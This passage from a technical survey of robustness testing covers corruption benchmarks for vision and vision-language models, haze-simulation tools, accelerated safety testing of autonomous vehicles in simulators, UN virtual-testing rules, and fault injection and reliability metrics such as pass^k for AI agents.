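| Model | Clear | Artificial fog | Real fog | Loss, artificial | Loss, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
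| A | 60 | 45 | 41 | 15 | 19 |
| B | 70 | 56 | 49 | 14 | 21 |
| C | 80 | 63 | 62 | 17 | 18 |
| D | 90 | 74 | 70 | 16 | 20 |

The scores in artificial and real fog have a correlation of 0.98, and both put the models in the same order. But the losses have a correlation of −0.8, so the models that artificial fog harms most tend to be the ones that real fog harms least. A buyer who only wants the best model for foggy roads could still use the artificial scores, but the clear-weather scores would have worked slightly better, with a correlation of 0.995. Agnihotri and colleagues' real models may not behave like this. Their analysis can't rule it out, but they could have tested for it with the procedure Taori and colleagues had published five years earlier. *DispBench* (2025) then extended the segmentation result to other vision tasks as "a safe assumption", but an uncontrolled correlation is weak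 support for that.

### Vision-language models

*Response Wide Shut?* (2025) reports that vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, are fairly robust to many common corruptions, presumably because their huge training sets contain many corrupted pictures. If so, the rule against training on the test corruptions, which Hendrycks and Dietterich set for their 2019 suite, has become almost impossible to enforce for these models.

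*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open models under 133 settings. On MMBench, a set of questions that depend heavily on the picture, severe darkening lowered the nine main models' scores by an average of only 1.6 points, while mild frosted-glass blur lowered them by 8.1. Changing a picture's resolution or shape lowered scores the most, by up to 34 points. Turning the picture upside down lowered scores more than 39 of the 42 graded corruptions did at their highest severity, but some of that loss may come from the test itself, because a flip can change the right answer to a question about which object is above another.

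Saxena and colleagues ordered the severities by how bad the pictures look. Their results mean that "low" and "high" aren't comparable across filters for a model, so a tester can't set one severity limit for the whole suite.

Each model was also tested with the pictures removed. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 90.2% of the MMBench questions correctly with clean pictures and 42.0% without any, so the pictures added 48.2 points. The worst perturbation lowered its score by 30.2 points, or 63% of that gain. On MMMU-Pro, a harder set of academic questions, the pictures added only 11.4 points for the same model. A small loss from perturbation there may simply mean that the model relied little on the pictures.

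Measuring accuracy alone can also miss the harm corruption does to a model's reliability. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models and found that mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy while making the models' probabilities less reliable. Some wrong answers had changed to right ones, but the changes were unstable. Sui and colleagues chose pictures whose answers respond to corruption, so their test is useful for diagnosing the problem but poorly suited to estimating how often it happens. Like Saxena and colleagues, they used artificial damage, so the results don't show how these models would rank on naturally bad photographs.

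### NRTK and MAITE

The Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) is open-source software intended to make perturbations more realistic. The software company Kitware develops it with funding from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO). CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) lists the lack of tools for operationally realistic conditions among the key problems in military AI testing. NRTK is part of the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, CDAO's programme for filling such gaps, which started with image classifiers and object detectors.

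NRTK's *v1.0.0* release notes list 27 perturbations. Twelve are familiar adjustments such as blur, noise and contrast. Eight are optical effects, most of which use pyBSM, a program that models how light passes through the atmosphere and a lens to become a digital image. The rest are geometric changes, haze, water droplets on the lens, and an experimental filter that uses generative AI.

A generic noise filter adds random numbers of the same typical size to every pixel of a finished picture, but in a real sensor the noise depends on the light. A pixel that collects about 10,000 photons varies by about 100 from one exposure to the next, or 1%, while a dark pixel that collects 100 varies by about 10, or 10%. Halving the diameter of the lens opening lets in a quarter of the light, which doubles this relative noise, and also doubles the blur from diffraction. A physical model calculates both the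 noise and the blur from that diameter, which an engineer can look up or measure, whereas a tester using generic filters has to guess how much noise goes with how much blur.

NRTK's *Concepts of Robustness in Computer Vision* divides the effects into those that occur before light reaches the sensor, inside the sensor, and afterwards, for instance in compression. The order matters. Haze, for example, softens the scene before the sensor adds noise, so applying a haze filter to an already noisy image wrongly fades the noise as well.

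MAITE (2025), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, connects perturbations to the model under test through common interfaces for models, datasets, perturbations and metrics. Test tools from different authors are often incompatible. With MAITE, a tester writes small adapters for the model, dataset and metric once, and can then replace haze with droplets by changing one component.

### Finding the level at which a model breaks

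In the webinar *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data* (RichardWebster and Veenhuis, 2026), two Kitware engineers demonstrate the method on a detector for a drone. They raise NRTK's haze factor from 0 to 2.7 in 30 steps and run the detector at each one. They score it by mean average precision, which is high when the detector finds most objects and raises few false alarms. The score starts at 1.0, falls almost linearly and reaches zero at a haze factor of about 2.5.

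A straight line has no obvious breaking point, so the tester has to define one. If the drone's mission can tolerate a score as low as 0.8, the model breaks at a factor of about 0.5. If it can tolerate a score as low as 0.5, the model breaks at about 1.25. NRTK's developers advise setting the threshold before the test, based on the consequences of a missed detection. They also advise looking for cliffs, where slightly worse conditions cause a sudden collapse in performance. A coarse sweep can find a cliff's approximate location, and a finer sweep around it can locate it more precisely.

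Awadid and Robert, in *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, describe a similar procedure from the French research programme Confiance.ai. The tester states the largest acceptable change in the model's behaviour under a given perturbation. If the model narrowly fails, the tester weakens the perturbation until the model passes. That perturbation level is the model's limit, but the tester still has to report that the model failed the original requirement.

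The drone example shows how to use the software but isn't much of a test of the drone. RichardWebster and Veenhuis use a single image, as they acknowledge, and score the detector against its own detections on the clear version of that image, much as in Singh and colleagues' example. They also say the detector still finds nearby objects because a depth map makes the fog thickest at the horizon, but the code for the sweep doesn't supply a depth map.

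Omitting the depth map changes what a haze test measures. In the usual formula for haze, an object at distance d keeps a share e^(−kd) of its contrast, where k is the density of the haze, and the colour of the sky replaces the rest. With k = 1, an object at distance 1.0 keeps 37% of its contrast and one at 0.2 keeps 82%. According to NRTK's *Demonstrating Fog/Haze Perturbations*, the software puts everything at the same distance if it has no depth map, and uses the picture's average colour if it has no sky colour. The output is then in effect a lower-contrast copy of the picture, which a generic filter could also produce.

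Drone operators need even a proper haze factor converted to visibility in kilometres, so that they can put a limit in the flight manual and check it on a foggy day. Meteorologists measure visibility as the distance at which contrast falls to 5%, which in the formula means kd = 3. If one unit of distance is a kilometre, k = 0.5 corresponds to a visibility of 6 km and k = 2.5 to 1.2 km.

### Checking a suite against field data

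Synthetic suites let testers vary the severity of one condition while keeping the rest of the scene the same. They can add more and more fog to a street image without changing the traffic, the camera or the time of day. Field photographs don't allow this, so if a model does worse on ACDC than on Cityscapes, the cause may be snow, unfamiliar streets or a different camera. Synthetic images are also cheaper than field data, which are especially hard to collect for the most dangerous conditions because these are often the rarest.

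Field data are useful because they contain combinations of conditions that nobody thought to simulate. On a wet night, the road reflects headlights, drops on the lens scatter the light, and umbrellas obscure pedestrians. Running a rain filter and then a darkness filter reproduces little of this, and NRTK's *Validation and Trust* (2026) acknowledges that perturbations applied in sequence may not match effects that occur together. A synthetic suite covers a list of known conditions, and *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) argues that testing against such a list isn't enough and that developers also need a way to look for unknown conditions.

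Kitware engineers RichardWebster and Veenhuis call field data the gold standard and use synthetic tests to decide where to collect field data. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC*, a promotional page, describes NRTK's perturbations as "validated", but in February 2026 NRTK's developers listed only software checks, such as code correctness and reproducibility, as verified. The comparison with real degraded images was still in progress. The developers advise against using NRTK for certification or for precise predictions of real performance.

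A convincing check would need pairs of photographs of the same places in clear and bad weather, along with a measurement of the conditions, such as visibility in metres. ACDC already includes paired photographs. The tester would apply artificial weather to the clear photograph at the measured strength, then run many different models on the clear, altered and real bad-weather photographs. With only ten models, a measured correlation of 0.7 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9, and with fifty the range is still about 0.5 to 0.8.

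How closely synthetic and real results must agree depends on what the tester wants to conclude. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026), which addresses the same problem for computer-generated portraits, requires a synthetic benchmark to at least rank models in the same order as real data, and also measures the average gap between the two sets of scores. Matching rankings are enough for choosing between models. A claim that a detector works down to 2 km of visibility needs a small gap at that visibility. A claim about robustness needs the accuracy lost under the filter to agree with the accuracy lost in real conditions, after accounting for ordinary accuracy. The tester should examine each kind of weather separately, because Agnihotri and colleagues' good average concealed a poor result for fog. If the tester adjusted the filter to match some of the photographs, only the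 remaining photographs can be used to check it.

Taori and colleagues found that performance on some filters predicted natural robustness, but training models on those filters did not produce it. Developers who want to use a suite to improve a model therefore also need to test whether training on its perturbations helps in real conditions. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) includes such a test. The researchers first apply perturbations to recorded sensor data, then to the live sensors of a real vehicle. Finally, they train a driving model on perturbed data and test whether it copes better with real weather.

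## Driving and robot simulators

A perturbation suite alters a picture and checks the model's answer, but a car or robot's decisions also affect what it senses next. If a driving program brakes late, the car ends up closer to the one in front, which changes its next camera image. A simulator calculates how the vehicle and its surroundings respond to each command, and then what the sensors would pick up. Nobody gets hurt in a simulated crash, and the tester can restart from the same position as often as necessary. The tester can also create frequent dangerous events, which are very rare in ordinary driving.

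### How far a car must drive without failing

Suppose a driving system is acceptable if it fails no more than once in a million kilometres. If failures occur independently at a rate of λ per kilometre, the chance of driving n kilometres without one is e^(−λn). For 95% confidence, the test must be so long that a system exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of completing it without a failure:

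e^(−λn) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05) ÷ λ ≈ 3 ÷ λ

With λ at one failure per million kilometres, the car has to drive about three million kilometres without failing. One failure raises the total to 4.7 million kilometres, and two raise it to 6.3 million. Even a car twice as safe as required has only a 22% chance of driving the first three million kilometres without a failure.

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, put the crash rate of average US drivers at about 1.9 per million miles. To show that a car crashes no more often, a tester would need about 1.6 million miles without a crash. There are roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so the same calculation gives 250 million miles (400 million kilometres) without a death. Strictly speaking, the mileage count starts again whenever the developer changes the software.

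The formula also assumes that failures don't come in clusters. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) analysed 479 occasions between 2017 and 2019 when test cars in California dropped out of autonomous mode. Waymo's monthly counts had about twice, and Pony AI's three times, the variance that independent failures would produce. Once the analysis allowed for this extra variance, an apparent 2% monthly improvement in Waymo's rate was no longer distinguishable from no change.

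### Importance sampling

Running many simulators at once helps, but if the simulated traffic is realistic, nearly all of the computing goes on uneventful driving. Accelerated testing makes dangerous situations more common and then corrects the result. The usual method, importance sampling, has four steps:

1. Estimate from traffic data how likely each situation x is on real roads. Call this P(x).
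2. Choose another set of probabilities, q(x), that makes dangerous situations more common.
3. Run n simulations with situations drawn from q, and record A = 1 for a crash and A = 0 otherwise.
4. Multiply each crash by P(x) ÷ q(x), its weight, and average over all the runs.

crash rate ≈ (1/n) · Σ A(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ) ÷ q(xᵢ)

Suppose the car ahead brakes hard in 1 run in 1,000, and the system under test crashes in 2% of those runs and in no others. Its true crash rate is 1 in 50,000. To estimate this rate to within about 30%, with 90% confidence, a tester needs to see around 30 crashes, which takes 1.5 million ordinary runs.

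Now the tester makes the car ahead brake hard in half of the runs. After 3,000 runs, about 1,500 have included hard braking and 30 have ended in a crash. Each crash has a weight of 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002. The estimate is therefore 30 × 0.002 ÷ 3,000, or 1 in 50,000, which is the same answer as before from 500 times fewer runs.

The method works badly if the tester has misjudged which situations are dangerous. A single crash in a run without hard braking would have a weight of 0.999 ÷ 0.5 = 1.998, as much as 999 of the other crashes combined, and would raise the estimate to about 1 in 1,460. If q gives some fatal situation no chance of occurring, the estimate leaves out those crashes. The tester also has to get p right. If real drivers brake hard twice as often as the tester assumed, the true crash rate is twice the estimate, and more simulation won't reveal the error.

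In real traffic, many vehicles each make a new choice every moment. The weight of a whole drive is the product of the ratios for all those choices, so if the tester alters hundreds of them, a few runs can far outweigh the rest. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan et al., 2021) avoids this by altering the choices of only a few vehicles at critical moments. All the other choices keep their natural probabilities, so their ratios are 1. This is a reasonable shortcut because most crashes involve few vehicles. In 2018, crashes involving one or two vehicles accounted for about 91.5% of US traffic deaths.

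### The Mcity experiment

Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and their colleagues at the University of Michigan then trained a neural network to decide which background vehicle should do something dangerous, and when. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, made no progress because almost every moment of driving was uneventful. Their "dense" version discards those moments. In one comparison, it removed 99.3% of the time steps, and the network learned to cause crashes.

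Tests of the method ran in simulation and on two tracks: the American Center for Mobility's highway loop and Mcity, the university's mock town. On the tracks, a real Lincoln running the open-source driving program Autoware drove among virtual cars, whose positions the simulator sent to Autoware. The table gives the number of runs needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Accelerated traffic | Speed-up |
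|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m, simulated | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km, simulated | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Roundabout, simulated | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Mcity | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

The evidence for accelerated testing is strong on the simulated highway. Feng and colleagues ran 234 million ordinary tests there, and the weighted results from the accelerated traffic matched them, including in crash type and impact speed. They also found that training the network another way led to an underestimate of the crash rate, so a mistake in the testing method can make a car look safer than it is. The speed-up at Mcity was calculated, because nobody drove 21 million ordinary runs there for comparison.

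Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that on average the estimates equal the results from their model of ordinary traffic. They go further and argue that the model represents safety on real roads because it is built on real driving data. That claim depends on how good the model is, and the model covers only road layouts and moving vehicles, leaving out factors such as weather.

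Feng and colleagues built the original highway version, described in the 2021 paper, from recordings of instrumented cars around Ann Arbor. They kept only highway driving in daylight on dry roads and counted how often drivers accelerated, braked or changed lanes in each situation. Once a second, the simulation draws each vehicle's next move independently from those frequencies. Over about 20,000 simulated kilometres, speeds and gaps between vehicles closely matched the recordings. Two standard models of driver behaviour, calibrated on data from elsewhere, produced much less natural traffic.

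This is good evidence about ordinary driving but weak evidence about crashes. A manoeuvre that real drivers make once in a million kilometres would be expected only 0.02 times in 20,000 kilometres. The model could get its frequency wrong by a factor of ten, or omit it, without noticeably changing the distribution of speeds and gaps. The crash rate would still be wrong, and importance sampling would only estimate that wrong rate with fewer simulations.

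### EAST and faults in simulated robots

The frequency of many robot faults is unknown, so testers can't calculate the weights, but they can still inject the faults and see what the robot does. In *EAST*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) presented a system for doing this in a digital twin, a detailed virtual copy of a physical system. The twin is a two-armed robot in the simulator RoboTwin 2.0.

Their fault model is based on published failures. They collected 107 entries about hazards and failures from 15 papers and kept 81 that described either harm or a safety condition that a program could check. From these they derived eight kinds of fault:

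- Perception: hide the target object in the camera image.
- Instructions: delete the target from the instruction, or swap the roles of two objects.
- Scene: move an object, or change its friction.
- Commands: override the gripper, or delay one arm.
- Timing: release an object before the other hand is ready to take it.

EAST chooses all its tests before the first run. It removes duplicates, rejects faults that don't apply, such as a changed instruction for a robot that takes no instructions, and spreads the remaining tests across tasks and faults. Choosing the tests in advance makes the plan easy to repeat, but unlike the adaptive attacks on image and language models, EAST can't use earlier failures to test a weakness further.

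Tian and colleagues tested two control programs, ACT and RDT, each on six tasks, such as handing over a block, using a hammer and opening a microwave. There were 74 possible combinations of program, task and fault. They compared EAST with choosing valid faults at random and with a rule that always picked the first fault that applied. Each method had 600 attempts.

| | EAST | Random | Simple rule |
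|---|---|---|---|
| Valid tests | 515 | 546 | 600 |
| Tests with a safety violation | 182 (35%) | 197 (36%) | 248 (41%) |
| Violation, but task completed | 82 | 93 | 106 |
| Distinct patterns of failure | 27 | 39 | 8 |
| Combinations tried, of 74 | 74 | 59–63 | 12 |

EAST's advantage is coverage, as it tried every combination in each of five repetitions, although only 63 combinations produced valid evidence. Random choice found more kinds of failure, so a tester who mainly wants to discover new problems has little reason from these results to prefer EAST.

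In all three columns, more than 40% of the runs with a violation still completed the task, so a success check that looked only at the final state would have passed them. In one case, the researchers changed "place the container on the plate" to "place the plate on the container". RDT released an object in the wrong place, then completed the original task. The safety check counted a placement error of more than 5 cm sideways or 3 cm vertically as a violation. Such an error may be serious with a pan of hot oil, but it is minor with an empty container.

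It is less clear how many of the violations were due to the faults. In a separate experiment with 200 runs per fault, five very different faults (deleted targets, swapped roles, moved objects, changed friction and delayed arms) each led to violations in 33.5% or 34.0% of runs. These rates would probably differ more if the kind of fault mattered much, and the choice of task may have mattered more. Releasing the block too early led to a violation in all 200 runs, but that fault is almost a violation in itself.

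Tian and colleagues report no violations in 600 runs without a fault, but this may be partly because of how they define a safety failure. Their definition requires the robot to have encountered the challenge that the fault was meant to create, and a run without a fault contains no such challenge. It would be fairer to apply the same collision and placement checks to every run, with or without a fault.

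The results are highly repeatable in the simulator. All 1,600 exact replays in the separate experiment reproduced the original behaviour, as did 80 replays of eight selected cases with different random seeds. But nobody has tested any of the failures on a physical robot, where Tian and colleagues acknowledge that contact forces, sensing and controller timing can differ from the simulation.

### Errors that spread between driving modules

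A driving system has several modules that depend on one another, so an error in one can cause errors in the next. In 2024, a group led by Fenglian Pan measured this effect in a physics-based simulator. The researchers injected errors into three modules: one that finds objects in the camera image, one that locates them in three dimensions, and one that estimates the car's position. They varied the weather and the schedule of faults according to a plan.

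Their model divides each module's error rate into two parts:

error rate of module m = its own rate + the rate triggered by recent errors in other modules

Suppose the positioning module makes four errors an hour by itself. The object detector makes six, and these cause an average of 0.5 positioning errors each. The positioning module therefore makes 4 + 6 × 0.5 = 7 errors an hour in total. An engineer who saw only the total might spend months improving the positioning module, even though fixing the detector would remove three of the seven errors.

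Models that treated the modules as independent fitted the simulated data less well. The simulator is especially useful here because the tester knows which errors were injected and when, whereas it can be hard to tell from a road log which module failed first. Pan and colleagues classify the experiment as a virtual accelerated test. They caution more generally that mechanisms found with artificial faults need confirmation from field records before being used to estimate failure rates.

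### The gap between simulation and reality

Simulators make contact and timing too perfect, as Singh and colleagues describe. Virtual cameras also produce images that are too clean, and simulated road users may be too polite, or reckless in unrealistic ways. A program trained in a simulator can learn to exploit these errors, which inflates its simulated score.

The most direct way to check a simulator is to record a real run, set up the same road, speed and starting position in the simulator, and compare the two. This is easy for a single component, such as the brakes. With a complete driving system, small differences add up, because a car that brakes a tenth of a second later soon faces a different scene. For complete systems, repeating the real and simulated runs many times and comparing the range of outcomes makes more sense.

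Matched runs also give a bound on the simulator's error. Suppose that in 20 pairs of emergency stops, the real car travels 1.1 metres further than the simulated one on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.6 metres. If the differences follow a normal distribution, about 95% of future real stops should be between 0.2 metres shorter and 2.4 metres longer than the simulation predicts. A simulated car that stops 2 metres from a pedestrian has therefore not convincingly passed the test, but one that stops 3 metres away probably has. The bound applies only to conditions like those in the 20 pairs, so if they were all run on dry asphalt, they provide little information about stopping on ice.

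As with artificial fog, a correlation between simulated and real outcomes may be enough for choosing between systems. In *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2020), Abhishek Kadian and colleagues scanned a laboratory, built a virtual copy of it, and ran nine robot navigation programs in both. The correlation between success rates in the simulator and the real room was only 0.18. The programs had learned to slide along virtual walls, which the real robot couldn't do. After the researchers changed the simulator's settings, the correlation rose to 0.844. A simulator tuned this way needs to be checked against new pairs of simulated and real runs, and even a high correlation doesn't show that the simulated failure rate is correct.

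Rare events also make it hard to check a simulator. If simulation and reality agree on whether the car passes in all of 60 matched runs, the same formula gives an upper limit of about 3 ÷ 60, or 5%, on how often they disagree, which is far above one in a million. Testers can't stage thousands of real crashes to lower that limit, so they rely on hard braking, near misses, and separate checks of each component.

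### The UN rules on virtual testing

Manufacturers will soon have to justify their simulators to regulators in much of the world. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum in Geneva adopted the first global rules for fully automated vehicles. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, officials expect them to take effect in January 2027. The same requirements appear in two instruments, which GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, lists as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. The first falls under a 1958 agreement whose member countries accept one another's approvals. The second falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States and China and has no such provision.

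Manufacturers have to combine virtual, track and road tests in a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to go on the market, rather than a single performance threshold. Test environments, including virtual tools, must meet "strict credibility criteria", according to UN News (2026).

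According to London, in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, the draft rules that a UN working party approved in January would require manufacturers to state their simulations' scope, limitations and assumptions, identify sources of uncertainty, estimate numerical errors, and explain differences between simulated and real results. London works for rFpro, which sells simulation software and stands to benefit from the rules.

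The EU already had similar requirements. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) has authorities judge a virtual toolchain, the set of linked programs that simulate the vehicle, its sensors and the traffic, by five properties:

- Capability: what the simulation can represent, and what the risks of relying on it are.
- Accuracy: how closely it reproduces real measurements.
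- Correctness: whether its data and algorithms are sound.
- Usability: what training and experience its users need.
- Fitness for purpose: whether it suits the vehicle and the conditions in question.

A toolchain can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a toolchain that predicts braking distances on dry roads to within a few centimetres is accurate, but it isn't fit for testing a car that will drive on snow.

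Regulators may also use simulation for their own checks. A European Commission proposal from April, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would allow assessors to run confirmatory tests virtually, though these should stay within the toolchain's scope and capability. But if the assessor uses the manufacturer's simulator, the confirmatory test will have the same errors as the original. A few track runs chosen by the assessor would be a more independent check.

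The new rules also require manufacturers to keep monitoring performance once the vehicles are on the road, where fleets can cover distances that no test programme could. The Korea Herald cites an estimate of 8,000 robotaxis in China and the United States in 2025. If each drove 200 kilometres a day, they would cover three million kilometres in two days and 400 million in about eight months. Data from these cars can be combined into one result only if they all run the same software, and any failures on the road could harm passengers and pedestrians.

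## Fault injection for AI agents

An AI agent does most of its work through other people's software. To rebook a flight, it calls a search service, reads the reply, then calls a booking service and perhaps a payment service. Any of these can be slow or overloaded, or can change its data format without warning. Testers break these tools on purpose to see whether the agent still finishes the job. Netflix engineers popularized the general method, under the name chaos engineering, by causing failures in their own live service. Most tests of agents use simulated services so that mistakes, such as cancelling the wrong flight, harm nobody.

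### Intercepting a tool call

The language model in an agent calls a tool by writing a request, such as "search_flights" with two cities and a date. The scaffold runs the matching function and returns the reply to the model as text. A tester can put a small wrapper program between the agent and its tools, as Iannillo does in *ChaosLLM* (2025). The wrapper can pass a request on normally, return an error without running the tool, or run the tool and alter its reply.

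| Fault | What the agent receives | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | An error message | Trying again |
| Rate limit | A refusal, because of too many requests | Waiting, then trying again |
| Truncated data | 3 of the 12 flights, with no warning | Noticing that some are missing |
| Renamed field | "cost" where the manual says "price" | Working out what the field means |
| Stale data | Yesterday's number of free seats | Checking again before booking |

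A wrapper that injects faults at random may give one agent more faults than another. *ToolMisuseBench* (2026) avoids this with a fault plan that the tester can replay exactly. Two agents may still face different problems, since if the plan breaks the third call, one agent may be searching for a flight while the other is paying for it.

Testers can attach the fault to a particular tool instead, but some agents never call that tool, so the fault never occurs. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), two such faults occurred in only 71% and 74% of their trials. The analysis left out all trials in which no fault occurred, which reduced the total from 1,920 to 1,694. Including them would have counted ordinary successes as fault tolerance.

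Simulated timeouts are also simpler than real ones. When a real booking service times out, the booking may have gone through and only the reply been lost, so a second attempt could buy a second seat. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) and Rabanser and colleagues describe wrappers that return a timeout without running the tool. An agent can therefore safely repeat a call in their tests, even where doing so with a real service could charge a customer twice. A tester could cover this case by running the tool and then discarding its reply.

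### Checking the final state

Agents can report the same result in many ways, so testers usually judge success by checking the database after the agent has finished. In one of Gupta's tasks, the agent has to book the cheapest flight from London to Paris for Bob. The database contains flight BA-200 for 500 and flight AA-500 for 300. The agent passes if the database ends up with a confirmed reservation on AA-500 in Bob's name. The same check works however the tester words the request, because the correct final state doesn't change.

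This check would also pass an agent that booked both flights, since it covers only AA-500. τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks from 2024, compares the whole final database with a target, so an extra booking counts as a failure.

An agent can pass that comparison without handling the fault. If the airline's policy forbids a cancellation, the database should stay unchanged, so an agent that gives up at the first timeout passes. Tasks like this make agents look more fault-tolerant than they are. A tester can find them by running an agent that does nothing and seeing which tasks it passes.

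The benchmark's tasks and answer keys also have to be correct. Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, and Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the corrected set, some answer keys contained wrong passenger details, and others required the agent to cancel flights that the policy did not allow it to cancel. Other tasks were ambiguous, or asked for something impossible because the dates had already passed. The highest accuracy of any agent was 83.1% on the 26 tasks, and 58.8% on all 50 according to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original set. Agents evidently passed some of the flawed tasks, because an agent that failed all 24 could not have scored above 52% on the full set.

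### Repeated runs and pass^k

An airline needs to know whether its agent will handle the same request correctly every time. τ-bench introduced a measure for this, pass^k, which is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent runs of a task:

pass^k = P(run 1 succeeds, and run 2, … and run k)

The metric pass^k, the probability that all k runs succeed, is easy to confuse with the older pass@k, the probability that at least one of them does. For an agent with an 80% chance of success in each run, pass^4 is 0.8⁴, or 41%, while pass@4 is 99.8%.

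Testers calculate pass^k for each task and then take the average. Two agents that each succeed in 80% of their runs over ten tasks can have very different scores. If one has an 80% chance of success on every task, its pass^4 is 41%. If the other always succeeds on eight tasks and always fails on two, its pass^4 is 80%. The second agent's owner can avoid giving it those two tasks, whereas the first agent could fail on any of the ten.

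The consistency score that Rabanser and colleagues use gives full marks to a task that an agent always fails, while pass^k gives it zero. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an early version of their formula gave zero to every task with mixed results until readers pointed out the mistake.

### ReliabilityBench

Gupta extends pass^k to a function of three settings, which he calls the reliability surface:

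R(k, ε, λ) = average over tasks of pass^k, with rewording of strength ε and faults of intensity λ

Here ε is the strength of the rewording, not the limit on pixel changes in attacks on image classifiers. At ε = 0.1, the tester swaps in synonyms, changes date formats and reorders the conditions. At ε = 0.2, the tester also adds irrelevant details, corrections and paraphrases. The numbers are labels, so 0.2 doesn't mean twice as much rewording as 0.1. The fault setting, λ, is also a label. In the appendix, λ = 0.2 corresponds to a failure rate of 17.5% per tool call, and half of the faults are timeouts or rate limits.

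The experiment measured six points on the surface, because it used three levels of ε, two levels of λ (0 and 0.2) and one value of k (2). Testing the settings together can at least show whether rewording does more harm when tools are also failing.

The experiment used two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, in two scaffolds. The ReAct scaffold alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and Reflexion adds a step in which the model reviews its own failures. The 20 tasks covered scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. There were 1,280 episodes, each a single attempt at one task.

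Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% with the original wording to 88.1% when tasks were reworded at ε = 0.2, and GPT-4o's fell from 95.0% to 88.8%. Each model ran 160 episodes at each level, so Gemini went from 155 successes to 141. But those episodes came from only 20 tasks, with eight attempts at each. If the rewording accidentally changed the meaning of two tasks, the 16 episodes affected could explain all 14 lost successes. GPT-4o's similar fall gives the result some support, but it attempted the same 20 tasks.

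The evidence about which kinds of fault do the most damage is much weaker. Gupta ran 80 episodes with each of four fault settings. The agents succeeded in 79 with timeouts, 78 with truncated data, 77 with a mixture of faults, and 75 with rate limits. He concludes that rate limits do the most damage, since the agents' success rate was 2.5 percentage points lower with them than with the mixture. That difference is two episodes, and its standard error is about 3.4 points.

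He also suggests that agents have trouble waiting before they retry. His published algorithm couldn't show this, because it draws a new random number for each call, regardless of the time since the last one. An agent that retries immediately therefore does as well as one that waits. At most, the experiment could show that some agents give up when they read a rate-limit message.

Gupta's preference for simple scaffolds also depends on a few episodes. At ε = 0.2, Gemini succeeded in 72 of 80 episodes with ReAct and 69 with Reflexion. It recovered from 38 of 47 visible faults with ReAct and 35 of 52 with Reflexion, a larger gap but one that chance could still explain. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) cites the result as consistent with its own finding that reflection alone doesn't make recovery reliable. Gupta's experiment gives that finding little support, though it may well be true.

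A few of the reported figures don't fit the design. Five travel tasks, run twice at each of three rewording levels, make 30 episodes, so the reported 87.5% success rate would require 26.25 successful episodes. Gupta also advises readers to expect 70–80% in production from an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark. That estimate isn't based on production data, and it could be right only for a service whose users and tools caused about as many problems as the simulated ones.

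### More runs or more tasks

All 1,280 episodes cost less than $10, so Gupta could have afforded more. Whether more runs would have helped depends on which kind of accuracy the tester wants to measure. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of items, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on all the items that could have been in the set.

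An agent that attempts 20 tasks eight times each might always succeed on 15, succeed half the time on four, and always fail on one, for an average success rate of 85%. If only these 20 tasks matter, the uncertainty comes entirely from the four with mixed results, and the 95% margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points. If the 20 are a sample from a wider population of tasks, the margin is about 13 points, because a different sample might have included more hard tasks or none.

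| | Margin for these tasks | Margin for similar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tasks, 8 runs each | ±3.5 points | ±13 points |
| 20 tasks, 80 runs each | ±1 point | ±13 points |
| 100 tasks, 8 runs each | ±1.5 points | ±6 points |

Ten times as many runs make the first margin much smaller but barely change the second. Only adding tasks reduces the second substantially, and that takes more work because somebody has to write the tasks and check their answers.

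A simple calculation that treats the 20 tasks as fixed gives a 95% range of roughly 3 to 14 points for Gemini's 8.8-point fall under rewording. Rewording therefore probably harmed performance on those tasks. How much it would harm performance on others is far less certain, particularly because Gupta gives results by domain but not for each task.

NIST also demonstrates a generalised linear mixed model, which gets more information from the same data. It estimates how difficult each question is and how capable each system is, and separates the variation between questions from the variation between runs of the same question. In a test with 22 language models and three benchmarks, this method often gave narrower margins than simpler ones, though it needs more assumptions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, compares two sets of questions on which a group of models averaged about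 83%. Results varied more between questions for word problems about tables, and more between attempts at the same question for logical fallacies. A tester would therefore benefit more from writing new questions about tables and from repeating runs on the fallacies.

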